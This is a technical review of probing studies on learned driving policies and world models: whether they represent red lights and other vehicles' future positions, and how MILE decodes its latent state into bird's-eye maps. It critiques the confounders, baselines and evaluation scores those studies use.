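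These results show that a controller can extract usable facts from the encoder after some further training, but they can't show that the original cloned policy used those facts, because its action layers had been removed. The people who wrote the controller supplied the rule "brake if the light is red".

Xiao and colleagues also let the cloned network drive with its own action layers, and it crossed 63% of lights on red in the new town and 74% in the training town. The linear probe had detected red lights from the cloned features with an F1 of 0.75 in the new town, so the network apparently made poor use of information that was fairly easy to extract. Another possible explanation is that the probe was tested on frames from the autopilot's drives, and the light was harder to read from the positions the cloned policy drifted into.

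### Red light, or a stop at a junction?

The red-light probe may have been reading the autopilot's braking, but a rough calculation suggests that braking alone can't explain the scores. Suppose the car braked at every hazard, and the red-light and vehicle probes both read only a single braking signal. Red-light frames would have to make up 60% of all braking frames to give an F1 of 0.75 for red lights, and vehicle frames would have to make up 68% to give 0.81 for vehicles. At least 28% of braking frames would then have to include both a red light and a vehicle within 10 metres. Queues at lights would produce some of these frames, but probably not that many.

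A combination of signals is harder to rule out. The encoder receives the car's speed and the navigation command as inputs. A stationary car with an instruction to turn at the next junction is probably waiting at a light, so a linear probe can combine these two signals to predict a red light without using the camera. Speed and command also help to predict braking, so training on actions tends to preserve them in the encoder's features. ImageNet pretraining doesn't, which makes it a weak comparison here.

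The inverse model's score adds to the suspicion that the red-light probe is picking up braking rather than the light itself. That model can infer braking from the drop in speed between two observations, so it has less need to detect the light, yet its red-light score was close to that of cloning. Xiao and colleagues show images from the unseen town in which the cloned encoder's activations are strong around traffic lights, which supports real detection, but they show only a handful. They did not report two simple checks, which were to train a probe on speed and command alone and to score the red-light probe only on frames where the car was braking.

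### Frozen encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly start from an encoder pretrained on general images or video and test whether it should be fine-tuned on driving data. Two of them reach different results. The first, *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared encoders on Waymo's end-to-end dataset, using a score out of ten that rewards plans close to the recorded path. An encoder from a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, scored 8.17 when frozen and 8.13 when fine-tuned on driving. The difference was clearer in average position error over five seconds, which was 1.88 metres for the frozen encoder and 2.19 metres for the fine-tuned one. The result reversed with a weaker starting point, where a frozen ImageNet encoder scored 7.39 and a fine-tuned encoder of the same size scored 7.79.

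Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrive*, found that training the encoder with the planner helped even when the encoder was already strong. Their encoder was V-JEPA 2, a video network, further trained on unlabelled driving videos. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the planner scored 85.7 out of 100 with the encoder frozen and 89.2 when the two were trained together. The two studies used different encoders, data and scores, so neither result refutes the other. How much driving data adds may depend on what the general pretraining covered.

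In an experiment similar to the one from 2020, Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder to support planning and predict future features, froze it, and attached a new planner. The new planner scored 90.2, compared with 86.7 with the encoder as it was before that training. The training therefore improved the encoder itself for planning, although the gain came from expert trajectories as well as future prediction.

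Neither study measured whether a red light or a pedestrian was easier to read afterwards, and the driving scores are a poor substitute for that measurement. The first version of NAVSIM's score covers collisions, road boundaries, progress and comfort, but not traffic lights. The second version includes them, but every method in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison gets 99.8 or 99.9 on that part. *DriveZero* (2026) shows the problem on nuPlan, another benchmark whose score omits lights. Adding a red-light objective to a policy that receives the light's state as an input reduced violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six overall driving scores got worse. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (2026), which attaches a small planner to a frozen video encoder, also evaluates the planner on NAVSIM.

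Other studies test what can be read from encoders that never learned to copy a driver. *Orbis 2* (2026) fits linear probes to frozen features from a driving world model to predict depth and the type of object at each point in the image. *Mask What Matters* (2026) predicts the same two things with larger decoders. Its encoder learned by filling in hidden parts of driving videos. Hiding the visually important parts, instead of random blocks, raised the overlap between predicted and true object regions from 51.9% to 73.2%. DINOv3, trained on general images, reached 72.0%, so training on driving video gave little advantage on this measure.

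*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares how well pretrained encoders separate objects in an image with how well a driving agent copes with unfamiliar conditions. The two had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet accuracy correlated more strongly with the agent's performance, at 0.92, so the link may reflect the encoders' general quality more than whether they represent any particular fact about the road.

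Some newer driving systems can't be used to answer this question because they also learned from perception labels. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) freezes an encoder that had learned to output lane lines and the car ahead, so its features should contain them. The system displays the lane lines but never uses them for steering. In *DRIFT*, Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions about the scene from a driving network's features, but that network had also learned from labelled objects and maps. Their average language score is also an imprecise measure of hazard recognition. It was 94.88 out of 100 with features from the laser-scanner branch alone, against 95.37 with camera features, even though a laser scanner is badly suited to reading the colour of a light.

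*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert trajectories don't explicitly identify which traffic light determines the correct action, and adds labels for that light. None of these newer studies tests that argument by probing a modern camera policy trained only on actions.

In the study closest in method, *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Liang, Lou and colleagues froze three driving networks and trained linear readouts on separate features for other road users, the map, and the car's own motion and plan. They trained the readouts to predict whether the car would crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. For DriveTransformer, a frame shortly before a failure received a higher risk score than an ordinary frame 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the best monitor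 that used only the network's outputs.

This readout predicts coming failure, and it can score well even if the features don't identify the hazard. When Liang and colleagues removed the features for the car's own motion and plan from the trained readout, a score summarising its precision and recall fell from 0.363 to 0.217. Removing the features for other road users lowered it only to 0.336, and removing those for the map made almost no difference. The readout therefore relied mainly on the car's own motion and plan.

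## Do driving policies represent where other vehicles will go?

Xiao and colleagues' hazard probes test for present conditions, such as whether a vehicle is in the lane. To merge or turn across traffic, a driver must also anticipate where that vehicle will be a few seconds later. In the 2025 workshop paper *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues looked for such forecasts in policies trained by behaviour cloning. In June 2026, Jeon and colleagues extended the work to reinforcement learning and larger training sets. In both studies, linear probes recovered the future position of the policy's own car better than the future positions of other vehicles.

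### Vehicle lists instead of camera images

All the models in these studies receive a list of nearby vehicles, with properties such as speed and size, and a list of short road segments. They do not receive camera images.

The behaviour-cloning policy is a transformer with 1.4 million weights. Its input covers five time steps, or half a second, and includes up to 127 other vehicles and the 200 nearest road points. It learns to output the recorded driver's next small movement, which Jeon and colleagues calculated from the recorded positions because the dataset contains no steering or pedal data.

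The reinforcement-learning policy has 1.2 million weights and receives only the current time step. It learns by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a scene. The method comes from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), where agents gain 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. The agents get no points for correct forecasts, so the policy will learn to forecast only if that helps it drive.

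The third model, SMART, is a traffic simulator. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) cut every vehicle's path into half-second pieces and matched each piece to an entry in a vocabulary of typical movements. The model predicts each vehicle's next entry, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because it is trained to forecast, its features should contain forecasts, which makes it a useful reference for the two policies.

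All the data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For the two policies, Jeon and colleagues removed scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because their simulator could not handle them, leaving about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes. The results for these policies therefore don't cover red lights or crossing traffic at signalled junctions.

The remaining scenes are also less varied than their number suggests. According to Waymo, the dataset's scenes are nine-second windows, which can overlap, cut from 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each. Only two windows fit in a recording without overlapping, but the dataset has about four scenes per recording. Training on eight times as many scenes therefore doesn't mean training on eight times as much distinct traffic.

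### What a 12.5-metre cell hides

The probe predicts which grid cell each vehicle will occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The 8 by 8 grid extends 50 metres from the policy's own car in each direction, so its cells are 12.5 metres on each side.

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car crosses a 12.5-metre cell in 0.83 seconds. Suppose the car ahead starts braking at 4 m/s². After one second, it is ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere in a cell, those 2 metres change the correct answer in 2/12.5 = 16% of cases. After two seconds, the difference is 8 metres, which changes the answer in 64% of cases. A probe could therefore do well at one second without detecting whether the car ahead is braking.

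The grid is just as coarse sideways. A lane is usually about 3.5 metres wide, so a cell spans more than three lanes, and a car that cuts in from the next lane may stay in the same cell. But the policy's own car sits at a corner where four cells meet, so a car directly ahead can switch cells by drifting half a metre to one side.

### How much the features add to the input

In the workshop study, F1 for other vehicles stayed below 20%, while accuracy for the policy's own car was at least 40% at every horizon. In the 2026 paper, F1 for the behaviour-cloning policy was below 10% for other vehicles and above 50% for its own car. Part of that gap arises because the policy receives its own destination as an input, which already gives the probe a lot of information about the car's path.

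A probe that always named the same cell would have a macro F1 of at most 1/64, or 1.6%, so the probes did find something. Still, a score below 10% is surprisingly low. If a linear probe has a vehicle's current position *p*, it can reproduce the grid exactly by giving each cell with centre *c* the score

*c*·*p* − ‖*c*‖²/2,

which is highest for the nearest centre. It could then answer that every vehicle will stay in its current cell. After one second, that answer is right for every parked car, and for 60% of cars moving along the grid at 5 m/s. The equal weight that macro F1 gives to rarely visited cells lowers the score, but the way the researchers scaled the inputs or trained the probe may also be responsible.

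The published list of inputs adds to the doubt because, for each surrounding vehicle, it includes "goal position" but no current position. This is probably a labelling error, since Cornelisse and colleagues' agents receive the relative positions of other vehicles. If the list is right, the policies receive each vehicle's destination, which makes a low score even harder to explain.

The gain over the raw-input baseline is more informative than the score itself. The table gives this gain in points of F1.

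| Policy and number of training scenes | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, 10,000 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
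| Behaviour cloning, 80,000, own car | 17.0 | 21.5 | 18.9 | 18.0 |

For behaviour cloning, the gain rose until 10,000 training scenes and then levelled off. The policy's rate of collisions with other vehicles on new scenes also levelled off, falling from 18.3% with 100 training scenes to 7.3% with 10,000 and remaining at 7.3% with 80,000.

With reinforcement learning, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes improved driving. The collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, and the policy covered 99% of the distance to its goal, up from 89%. But the policy's gain over its input in linearly readable information about other vehicles three seconds ahead fell from 7.0 points to 0.6, so the policy that drove best had hardly any gain. In their main text, Jeon and colleagues describe the gain from reinforcement learning as largely steady across horizons, which fits the smaller training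 sets but not the largest one.

They suggest that the policy increasingly favours its own plan and that it has little basis for long forecasts because its input covers only one time step. It may also have little need for long forecasts, because it can choose a new action every tenth of a second.

The probes also had more training data at larger scales. For behaviour cloning at the one-second horizon, the number of probe examples grew from 235,000 with 100 scenes to 140 million with 80,000 scenes. More examples also improve the raw-input probe, so the gain over that baseline can shrink even if the features are no worse. Comparisons between the two policies have a similar weakness, because the raw-input probe scored higher on self-play traffic, which suggests that this traffic is easier to predict.

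SMART's gain was similar to the behaviour-cloning policy's at one second, but it held steady out to four seconds, as expected of a model trained to forecast. However, SMART has no ego vehicle, so Jeon and colleagues chose one vehicle to play that role and probed only its nearest neighbour. The vehicles in this comparison therefore differ from those in the others.

### Straight roads and turns

With 80,000 scenes, the behaviour-cloning features improved the accuracy of one-second predictions by 11.5 points for vehicles going straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles, 5.2 for reversing vehicles and 11.3 for vehicles whose paths fit none of these categories. Straight and uncategorised paths make up more than 80% of the data and reversing less than 1%, so the policy was trained on far more of the easy cases.

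There is also a geometric reason to expect this pattern. If a car at position *p* keeps its speed *v* and heading θ, its position after *t* seconds is

*p* + *vt*(cos θ, sin θ).

A linear probe on the raw input can't multiply speed by direction, but a network can. If the network only extended each car's motion in a straight line, a probe on its features would still beat the raw-input baseline, with the smallest advantage where cars turn. Comparing a probe on the policy's features with one on straight-line forecasts would show whether the policy had learned anything about how drivers behave. The same probe on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the gain comes from the architecture.

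Jeon and colleagues also examined which vehicles showed the largest gain. With 100 training scenes, the gain had little to do with how close a vehicle would be one second later. With 10,000 or more, it was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. Among nearby vehicles, though, the gain did not distinguish those approaching from those moving away. Larger training sets apparently helped the policies filter out distant traffic, but avoiding a crash also requires knowing which nearby cars are getting closer.

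Results differed between the two attention layers probed in the behaviour-cloning policy. With 80,000 scenes, probes on the earlier layer predicted other vehicles' positions one second ahead better, by half a point of F1, while probes on the later layer predicted the policy's own position better, by almost two points. This fits a network that gathers information about traffic and then turns it into a plan, though the differences are small.

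### The last second before a crash

To see whether the policies anticipated collisions, Jeon and colleagues applied the probe to crashes in simulation. For each grid cell, they compared the probability *w* that the probe assigned to it before a crash with its average *a* over whole episodes, and plotted

(*w* − *a*)/*a*.

A value of 1 means the probe gave the cell twice its usual probability. The analysis leaves out cells with fewer than 100 collision cases.

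The behaviour cloning maps show only weak, scattered changes four, three and two seconds before the crash. The probability concentrates around the policy's own car only in the last second. The reinforcement learning maps look similar, but many cells are blank because that policy crashed so rarely.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies register the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it. One second leaves little time to brake. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents can brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s slows only to 11 m/s in one second and needs 3.75 seconds and 28 metres to stop.

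The maps are weaker evidence about what the policy represented earlier. They are centred on the car's current position, and four seconds before a crash the other vehicle may be ahead, behind or on a side road, with the collision point a few metres away or more than 50. Averaging over crashes would therefore scatter even perfect forecasts over many cells. In the last second, the vehicles are necessarily close together, so the probability would concentrate near the car even if the features contained only the current positions.

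A better test would measure, for each crash, the probability that the probe gave to the cell the other vehicle entered. It would also need close calls for comparison. A policy that anticipates a collision will often avoid it, so a sample of crashes contains mostly cases where the policy failed to anticipate the collision in time. If the signal appeared two or three seconds early in close calls but late in crashes, late anticipation would be a plausible cause of the crashes.

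### Driving on an empty road

In the workshop study, Jeon and colleagues varied the share of other vehicles that remained in 1,000 test scenes. The policies had more trouble reaching their goals when no other vehicles were left, although removing traffic should make driving easier. In 2026 the researchers repeated the test on 10,000 scenes with both policies. When a policy's car was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more scenes.

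Jeon and colleagues read this as a sign that the policies rely on other vehicles in a spurious way, probably because nearly all Waymo scenes contain several vehicles. The result shows that the policies are fragile, and driving off an empty road is a serious failure. But at least three different faults could cause it.

The simplest explanation is unfamiliar input. If a network has hardly ever received an empty vehicle list, its features may take values that its later layers never learned to handle. The policy could then fail on an empty road even if it used other vehicles sensibly in traffic. This explanation fits the smaller drop with more data. It fits the reinforcement learning result less well if the policy was trained exactly as Cornelisse and colleagues trained theirs, because they remove each vehicle once it reaches its goal, so scenes gradually empty.

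The policy may also use the vehicles ahead to infer where the lane goes. This helps in normal traffic, but a policy that depends on it will struggle when the traffic disappears. Alternatively, the policy may correctly speed up when the road is clear, but then take a bend too fast.

These explanations require different repairs, and further tests could distinguish them. If training with randomly emptied scenes closed the gap, unfamiliar input would be the likely cause. Comparing speeds before the car left the road would test the last explanation.

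Jeon and colleagues also looked at the probe for the car's own path in the 100 scenes with the largest gap. In the example they show, the car driving alone crashes after about four seconds, and the probe's predictions then stop leading to the goal. In traffic, the same policy crashes after about six seconds, but the predictions still lead to the goal and the car returns to the recorded path. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the policy drives poorly because its internal plan collapses. In this example, however, the plan collapses after the crash, so the collapse may be a result of the failure instead of its cause.

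A policy's behaviour can also depend on other vehicles for a good reason. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. The policies stopped at signs only when another vehicle was approaching, and in 62% of the violations there was no vehicle the car needed to respond to. Without traffic, such a policy would drive through every stop sign, because its reward penalised collisions but not crossing a stop line. A removal test therefore has to specify what the policy should do on an empty road. Staying on the road is a fair requirement, so the off-road result of Jeon and colleagues is more convincing than a general change in behaviour would be.

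### Predicted futures from camera images

Camera networks have to find vehicles before they can predict their paths. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) probed forecasts made from camera images. Its world model predicts the features of later frames, and a separate driving model receives such predictions as part of its input.

A probe was trained to detect hazards, using 5,095 clips that began without a hazard. The reported metric is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen frame with a hazard above one without. A score of 0.5 is chance.

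| Time ahead | Features of the first frame | Predicted features | Features of the real future frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 s | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 s | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 s | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 s | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Because the clips start without a hazard, the probe can't succeed by recognising one that is already there. The predicted features did better than those of the first frame at every horizon, and recovered between 49% and 78% of the improvement that the real future frame gave. Even the real frame's features reached only 0.79, so much of the remaining error comes from the encoder or the probe rather than the forecast.

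As with red lights, the car's action is a possible confounder. If the world model received the recorded driver's actions when it made these predictions, the probe could infer a hazard from the driver's braking, which isn't in the first frame. The actions do affect the predictions, since the average distance between predicted and real features at half a second was 0.42 with the true actions and 0.47 with the actions set to zero. Training a probe on the actions alone would show how much of the gain they explain.

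This probe also gives only a yes or no, so it can't locate the hazard or identify which vehicle is causing it. Driving scores are even less specific. The planner in *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) receives predicted camera features for one, two, three and four seconds ahead, and scores 89.9 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM. It also receives the current image, so a high score doesn't require the predicted features to contain the future position of any other car.

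## How does MILE turn its latent state into a map and a predicted future?

MILE's readout is a labelled map of the road around the car, both now and several seconds ahead, which is much more detailed than the output of a yes-or-no hazard probe. Hu, Corrado and colleagues trained MILE in CARLA to copy 32 hours of expert driving (*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, 2022). The expert was another network, which received the true map from the simulator. MILE has to reproduce the expert's acceleration and steering from one front camera, a small image of the planned route and the car's speed.

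### From a camera image to 512 numbers

An image network first turns the cropped frame, 320 by 832 pixels, into a grid of 40 by 104 positions with 64 features each. A flat image doesn't give distances, so for each position the network also estimates a probability *d*ₖ for each of 37 depth ranges. It then places a weighted copy of the position's features *u* at every depth along the line of sight:

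feature at depth *k* = *d*ₖ*u*.

In a step called lifting, the network copies each image feature to every depth range and scales each copy by that range's probability. If one range has a probability of 0.8 and the next 0.2, the first gets most of the feature. The camera's known position and lens geometry then determine where each copy lies in space.

Next, MILE divides the ground into 48 by 48 cells and adds up all the copies that fall in each cell, whatever their height. This produces a bird's-eye grid of features, still without labels, that contains about 147,000 numbers. Another network compresses the grid, together with short codes for the route and the speed, into a vector *x* of 512 numbers.

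Hu and colleagues wanted a short vector because the model also has to predict the next one, and longer vectors are harder to predict. When they tried grid-shaped states with roughly 40,000 to 160,000 dimensions, the car drove worse.

### Prior and posterior

MILE's latent state consists of a history *h*, 1,024 numbers that summarise what came before, and a random state *s* of 512 numbers. For each number in *s*, a network outputs a mean and a spread, and the model draws a value from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The randomness allows for events that the past doesn't determine, such as a light changing.

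The model updates its state five times a second. It first computes the new history from the old state and the last action *a*:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁).

(This follows the paper's list of layers. Its main equations bring in the action one step later, when the model draws *s*.) The model then has two ways to obtain *s*ₜ:

- The **prior** uses only *h*ₜ, so it is a forecast made before the new image arrives.
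- The **posterior** uses *h*ₜ and *x*ₜ, so it takes the new image into account.

Training pulls the two together by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For each of the 512 numbers, this is

log(σ₁/σ₂) + (σ₂² + (μ₂ − μ₁)²)/(2σ₁²) − ½,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the prior's mean and spread, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the posterior's. The penalty is zero when the two curves match. If both spreads are 1 and the means differ by 2, it is 2. Reducing it improves the forecast, but it also discourages the posterior from including details that the forecast could not have anticipated.

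To predict a future, MILE runs without new images. The policy chooses an action from the current state, *f* updates the history, the prior supplies the next *s*, and the cycle repeats. Hu and colleagues call this imagining. To prepare MILE for this, they drew *s* from the prior instead of the posterior in a quarter of training steps. Their published example runs for eight seconds, or 40 steps, although the training sequences had 12 steps.

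### The loss terms

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Distance from the expert's acceleration and steering | 1.0 |
| Map | Wrong labels in the bird's-eye map | 0.1 |
| Matching | Difference between prior and posterior | 0.001 |
| Image | Errors in rebuilding the camera image | 0 |

The weights don't show how much each term influenced the result, because the terms have different scales. Other terms that aren't in the table help the decoder separate neighbouring vehicles and pedestrians.

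MILE's mathematical derivation includes a decoder that rebuilds the camera image, but Hu and colleagues set the weight of that term to zero "for simplicity". Training therefore did not encourage the latent state to keep details such as the colour of a building. The state learned what to keep about the scene from predicting the expert's actions and the map labels.

### Drawing a map from a constant

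The map decoder starts from the same block of numbers for every scene, a 3 by 3 grid with 512 channels. Training sets these numbers, and they then stay fixed. The decoder doubles the grid six times, to 192 by 192, and the latent state adjusts the result at each resolution. For a channel with values *z* across the grid, the adjustment is

γ(*h*, *s*) × (*z* − mean of *z*)/(standard deviation of *z*) + β(*h*, *s*),

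where γ and β are learned functions of the state. This technique is called adaptive instance normalisation, and the image generator StyleGAN uses it too. Because γ and β are the same across the whole grid, the state can't write "vehicle" directly into one cell. It strengthens or weakens whole patterns, which the next layers combine into a vehicle at a particular place.

The finished map covers a square 38.4 metres on each side, divided into cells 20 centimetres wide. The decoder gives every cell a score for each of eight classes: background, road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, and red, yellow and green traffic lights.

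The decoder has 34.2 million weights, almost six times as many as the policy. It produces 36,864 labels from the 1,536 numbers in the state, so its weights must supply much of the map, such as the usual width of a lane or the shape of a car. Its output can therefore look like a sensible street map even when the state contains little information about the particular street.

### The policy never reads the map

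The equations for the map *y* and the action *a* have the same inputs:

*y*ₜ ~ Categorical(*l*(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ)),

*a*ₜ ~ Laplace(π(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ), 1).

Here *l* is the map decoder and π is the policy. Neither π nor the function *f* that updates the history takes the map as input, so the map can't affect the current action or any later one. Changing the trained decoder, for example to paint every traffic light green, would not change how the car drives.

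The decoder is an auxiliary head rather than a probe, because training backpropagates the map error through it into the latent state and the image encoder. Hu's doctoral thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2022), which includes this work, explains that the labels are meant to add knowledge from computer vision to the latent states. An accurate map would show that the state contains the labelled information, but not that the policy uses it or that imitating the expert alone, without the map labels, would have put it there.

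### What the driving tests show about use

Hu and colleagues tested MILE in a town and weather conditions that were absent from its training data, and they report a driving score and a reward. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The reward is the sum, over all time steps, of how well the car keeps its lane and speed and avoids infractions. MILE's driving score was 61.1, well above the previous best of 46.5. The table compares MILE with altered versions of it, with results averaged over three runs.

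| Version | Driving score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MILE | 61.1 ± 3.2 | 7,621 ± 460 |
| Trained without map labels | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 7,183 ± 107 |
| Trained without lifting to 3D | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 4,564 ± 1,791 |
| Trained without prior–posterior matching | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 6,084 ± 1,429 |
| Trained on single frames | 59.6 ± 3.6 | 6,630 ± 168 |
| MILE, never resetting its state | 62.1 ± 0.5 | 7,532 ± 1,122 |
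| The same, with noise in the past state | 48.8 ± 1.8 | 3,603 ± 780 |

Removing the map labels lowered the driving score by 6.1 points and the reward by 6%. This effect is modest given three runs, and the driving score is an unreliable measure, since it rose slightly when the researchers removed lifting or matching. Hu and colleagues recommend the reward instead, because a car that gets further along its route has more chances to commit an infraction.

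If the effect is real, map labels help in training. But comparing two separately trained networks can't show whether the finished policy uses what the decoder reads. The version without map labels also kept 90% of the driving score, so the policy learned most of its driving ability from expert actions alone. Training a map decoder on that version's frozen state would show how much map information the state gains from copying the expert, but Hu and colleagues do not report this experiment.

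Adding noise intervenes on the running network, so it gives better evidence about what the network uses. Hu and colleagues used it to test whether MILE ignored the past and relied on the current image. They had MILE carry its state forward through the whole drive, instead of recomputing it from the last 12 frames, and added noise to the past state. The reward fell from 7,532 to 3,603, so the past state does affect the driving.

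Memory is probably less valuable than the size of the drop suggests, since the single-frame version has no memory and still got a reward of 6,630. Noise hides information about the past, but it can also push the state to values that the later layers weren't trained to handle.

*World Models* (2018) measured the value of memory in a car-racing game without adding noise. A controller that received only a code for the current frame scored 632 on average, or 788 with an extra layer. One that also received the recurrent network's state scored 906. Memory helped there too, but neither experiment shows which remembered facts mattered. Noise in MILE's state disturbs information about lights, vehicles and the car's own motion at once. Isolating one of these would take a targeted intervention, such as steering or erasure.

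Hu and colleagues tested the predicted states by hiding the camera images for part of every two-second window of the drive. The driving score did not drop significantly until the images were hidden more than 30% of the time. The policy had only predicted states to act on during the gaps, so those states must have been good enough to drive with.

However, 30% of a two-second window is only 0.6 seconds, or three steps of the model. A car that held its steering and speed for 0.6 seconds would often be fine. Comparing MILE with a car that repeats its last action during each gap would show how much MILE's predictions contribute.

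The decoder's most persuasive output is a pair of eight-second futures that MILE sampled from the same starting point at a traffic light. In one, the car drives through a green light. In the other, the light turns yellow and then red, and the car stops. Hu and colleagues write that the car stops because the model imagines the light turning red.

The example shows that MILE can generate different futures in which the map and the action fit together. But a random draw might have made the policy brake first, and the braking might then have led the model to predict a red light. Each action affects the next predicted state, and in the expert's drives, braking near a light usually meant that the light was red or about to change, so the model could have learned to predict a red light from braking. A researcher could test this by forcing the car to keep driving in the predicted future and counting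 how often the light still turned red.

The paper's best evidence that MILE responds to traffic lights comes from an experiment on image size rather than from the map. Hu and colleagues trained versions of MILE on smaller camera images, in which lights are hard to see, and counted infractions per kilometre.

| Image size | Red lights run | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75 × 120 | 3.07 | 0.77 |
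| 150 × 240 | 2.39 | 0.35 |
| 300 × 480 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 600 × 960 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

At the lowest resolution, the car ran 24 times as many red lights as at full resolution, but hit only about three times as many vehicles. Fine image detail mattered most for red lights, as we would expect if the policy responds to the light itself. However, each resolution used a separately trained network, and the smaller sizes appear to have had only one run each.

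### How accurate are the decoded maps?

Hu and colleagues measure map accuracy by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. They plot IoU against the share of time without images and describe the predicted states as "fairly accurate". The paper's text and tables, including those in the appendices, give no IoU values for this test. Hu's thesis repeats the plot without giving any values either.

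Even a high IoU would need a baseline, because the decoder can draw much of the map correctly without information about the scene. The map is always centred on the car, which is usually on a road. Suppose the decoder always draws the same straight road, 10 metres wide, and the true road has the same shape but lies 2 metres further right. The two strips overlap by 8 metres and together cover 12, so the IoU is 0.67. A pedestrian drawn 2 metres from the true position would have an IoU of zero, because the two shapes wouldn't overlap.

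One baseline is to shuffle the states, so that the decoder gets a real state from a different frame, and score the map it produces. A blank state, such as the average over all frames, is another option, but it may be unlike anything in training, which could make the map unfairly bad. If the correct state scores 0.80 for road and a shuffled state scores 0.70, most of the accuracy comes from what roads have in common. Each class needs its own comparison, because pedestrians and lights cover so few cells that they hardly affect an overall score.

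Shuffling between frames with similar speeds and routes would be a stricter test. MILE receives speed and route as inputs, so a decoder could guess from these that a car standing at a junction is facing a red light, as Xiao and colleagues' red-light probe may have done.

Predicted maps should also be compared with a baseline made by shifting the last observed map to account for the car's motion. Roads and lane markings don't move, so this baseline should work well over gaps of about a second. A world model has to beat it on vehicles, pedestrians and changing lights. Hu and colleagues report none of these controls, so the published maps are good illustrations but weak evidence of what the state contains.

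### Driving world models in 2025 and 2026

Some later world models keep the map decoder mainly as a training aid, while others predict future features and never draw a map.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Raw2Drive*. They trained a world model on the true bird's-eye map from CARLA, along with a policy that learns by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions. They then trained a second world model on camera images to match the first model's internal states step by step and decode the same kind of map. The finished car uses only its own sensors. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) describes this training as distilling a world model from simulator state to pixels.

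The map decoder made a far larger difference in Raw2Drive than in MILE. On ten short test routes, Raw2Drive's driving score was 83.5 with the decoder and 17.4 without it. One likely reason is that MILE's encoder also learns directly from the expert's actions, whereas Raw2Drive trains its camera world model separately from the policy. When the camera model had extra heads to predict the reward and whether the drive would continue, the score fell to 34.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to neighbouring frames that look almost the same but have very different rewards.

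In another experiment, MILE connects a policy trained on states from the true map to states from the camera model, without further training. The policy scored 58.4, compared with 83.5 after fine-tuning. It had learned to drive from states derived from maps, so the camera states must contain much of the same information in a form that the policy can use. Decoding a map from the camera states wouldn't be enough to show this. However, the experiment tests the state as a whole, so it doesn't show which facts the policy needs.

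*World4Drive* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its planner proposes six trajectories for the current route instruction and predicts the future features for each. During training, it compares these predictions with the features of the real future frame, and a scoring network learns to identify the closest prediction from the predicted features alone. When driving, the planner follows the trajectory whose predicted future scores highest.

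The predicted future therefore helps choose the action, whereas MILE's decoded map never does. On nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, removing the world model raised the collision rate from 0.16% to 0.36% and the average position error from 0.50 to 0.61 metres. These results are open-loop, and the difference in collisions is roughly a dozen frames out of about 6,000 in the validation set. Removing the world model also removes its training signal, so some of the decline may come from poorer features rather than poorer action selection.

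World4Drive's predictions are much harder for people to read. The published figure shows the planned paths among labelled objects, but Zheng and colleagues state that they drew those objects from the dataset's true annotations because the model doesn't output any. The model does learn from object labels that another network generates automatically, so outside labels still influence its features.

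Yang, Lu and colleagues argue in *WorldRFT* that training a model to reconstruct the scene entangles perception with planning and makes the features less suitable for planning.

A world model with no map decoder needs a separate tool to read its features, such as the hazard probe that Xie and colleagues trained on predicted features or the linear probes for depth and object type in *Orbis 2*. The output of these probes is less vivid than MILE's maps, but the labels used to train them don't affect the features they read.

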